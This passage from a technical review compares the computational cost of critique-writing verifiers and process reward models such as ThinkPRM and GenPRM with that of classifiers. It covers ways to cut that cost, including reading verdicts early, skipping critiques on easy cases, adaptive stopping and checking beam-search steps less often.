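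The calculation favours the critic in some ways. It counts only the labels on critiques that passed ThinkPRM's filter and leaves out the compute used to write the training critiques. Averaging four critiques would divide each break-even point by four. The calculation also assumes that all the label sources produce equally good classifiers, but raw Monte Carlo labels do not. GenPRM may save little on labelling, since its labels took about as many continuations as Math-Shepherd's.

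Reinforcement learning also has to wait for the verifier's scores. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, a reward model that outputs a single number normally takes much less computation to run than the model being trained, because it needs only one pass over each response. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that scoring every response with a verifier doubles the computation training spends on inference. A critic can add much more. If a 7-billion-parameter model writes 500-token solutions and a 14-billion-parameter critic reads each one and writes 3,000 tokens about it, the critic uses 14 times as much computation as the model.

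The extra cost may still be worthwhile if the critic gives better training results, as it did in the *ScalePRM* experiment.

### Making critiques cheaper

Some verifiers' verdicts can be read before the verifiers finish writing. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (Gong and Chen, 2026) studies a 2-billion-parameter model that lists unsupported claims in coding assistants' reports. The list is empty if the model finds none, so the first token after the list's fixed opening shows whether it found any. Gong and Chen supplied the opening themselves and had the model write only the next token. This cut processing time for 2,015 reports by 85% and left F1 almost unchanged, at 83.43 instead of 83.41. The total number of tokens read and written fell by only 0.9% because the inputs were long.

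ThinkPRM can't save time by skipping the critique, because its verdict depends on it. If the user needs only the location of the first error, ThinkPRM could stop at the first step it rejects. If that error is equally likely to be in any of eight steps, stopping there would save about 44% of the critique on average. Correct solutions would still need a full critique.

Researchers have also shortened the reasoning of models that solve problems. *interwhen* (2026) stops a model once its answer has stayed the same several times in a row. This saved 2% to 55% of tokens without lowering accuracy on tasks such as mazes and number puzzles, though the researchers chose the best setting for each case after seeing the results. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses records of past rechecks to predict which new ones are unnecessary, and saves up to 20% of tokens at similar accuracy. Both results come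 from models that solve problems, so the savings may not carry over to verifiers, whose main job is checking.

A verifier could also write critiques only for difficult cases. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) first gives a one-token verdict and writes its reasoning only when its confidence is low. If a 14-billion-parameter verifier did this and wrote a 3,000-token critique for 30% of solutions, its average compute per solution would fall from 7 times the classifier's to 2.8 times. But *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* judges which of two responses people would prefer, not whether steps are correct.

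*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes two verifiers, DyVe and FlexiVe, that apply the same idea to reasoning. Zhao and colleagues list the 14-billion-parameter version of DyVe at 55.8 on ProcessBench, almost 20 points below GenPRM-7B with one critique per step. A simpler way to save compute is to run GenPRM without its Python checks, which lowers its score by only about a point.

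Developers also don't need an expensive verifier where a cheaper one does as well. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as an untrained judge on very easy problems, very hard problems and solutions from strong generators. Neither judge improved the results much in those cases, so a developer could use the cheaper one or none.

In beam search, the developer can save computation by running the verifier less often. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested letting the generator write several steps between checks. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, checking every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500, while checking every step reached 87.5% and used four times as much computation. All the verifiers in the study were classifiers. Checking less often could save even more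 with a critic, which accounts for a larger share of the computation. The best interval depends on the generator, though. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Khalifa and colleagues used in their beam search, did best on MATH-500 when the verifier checked every step.
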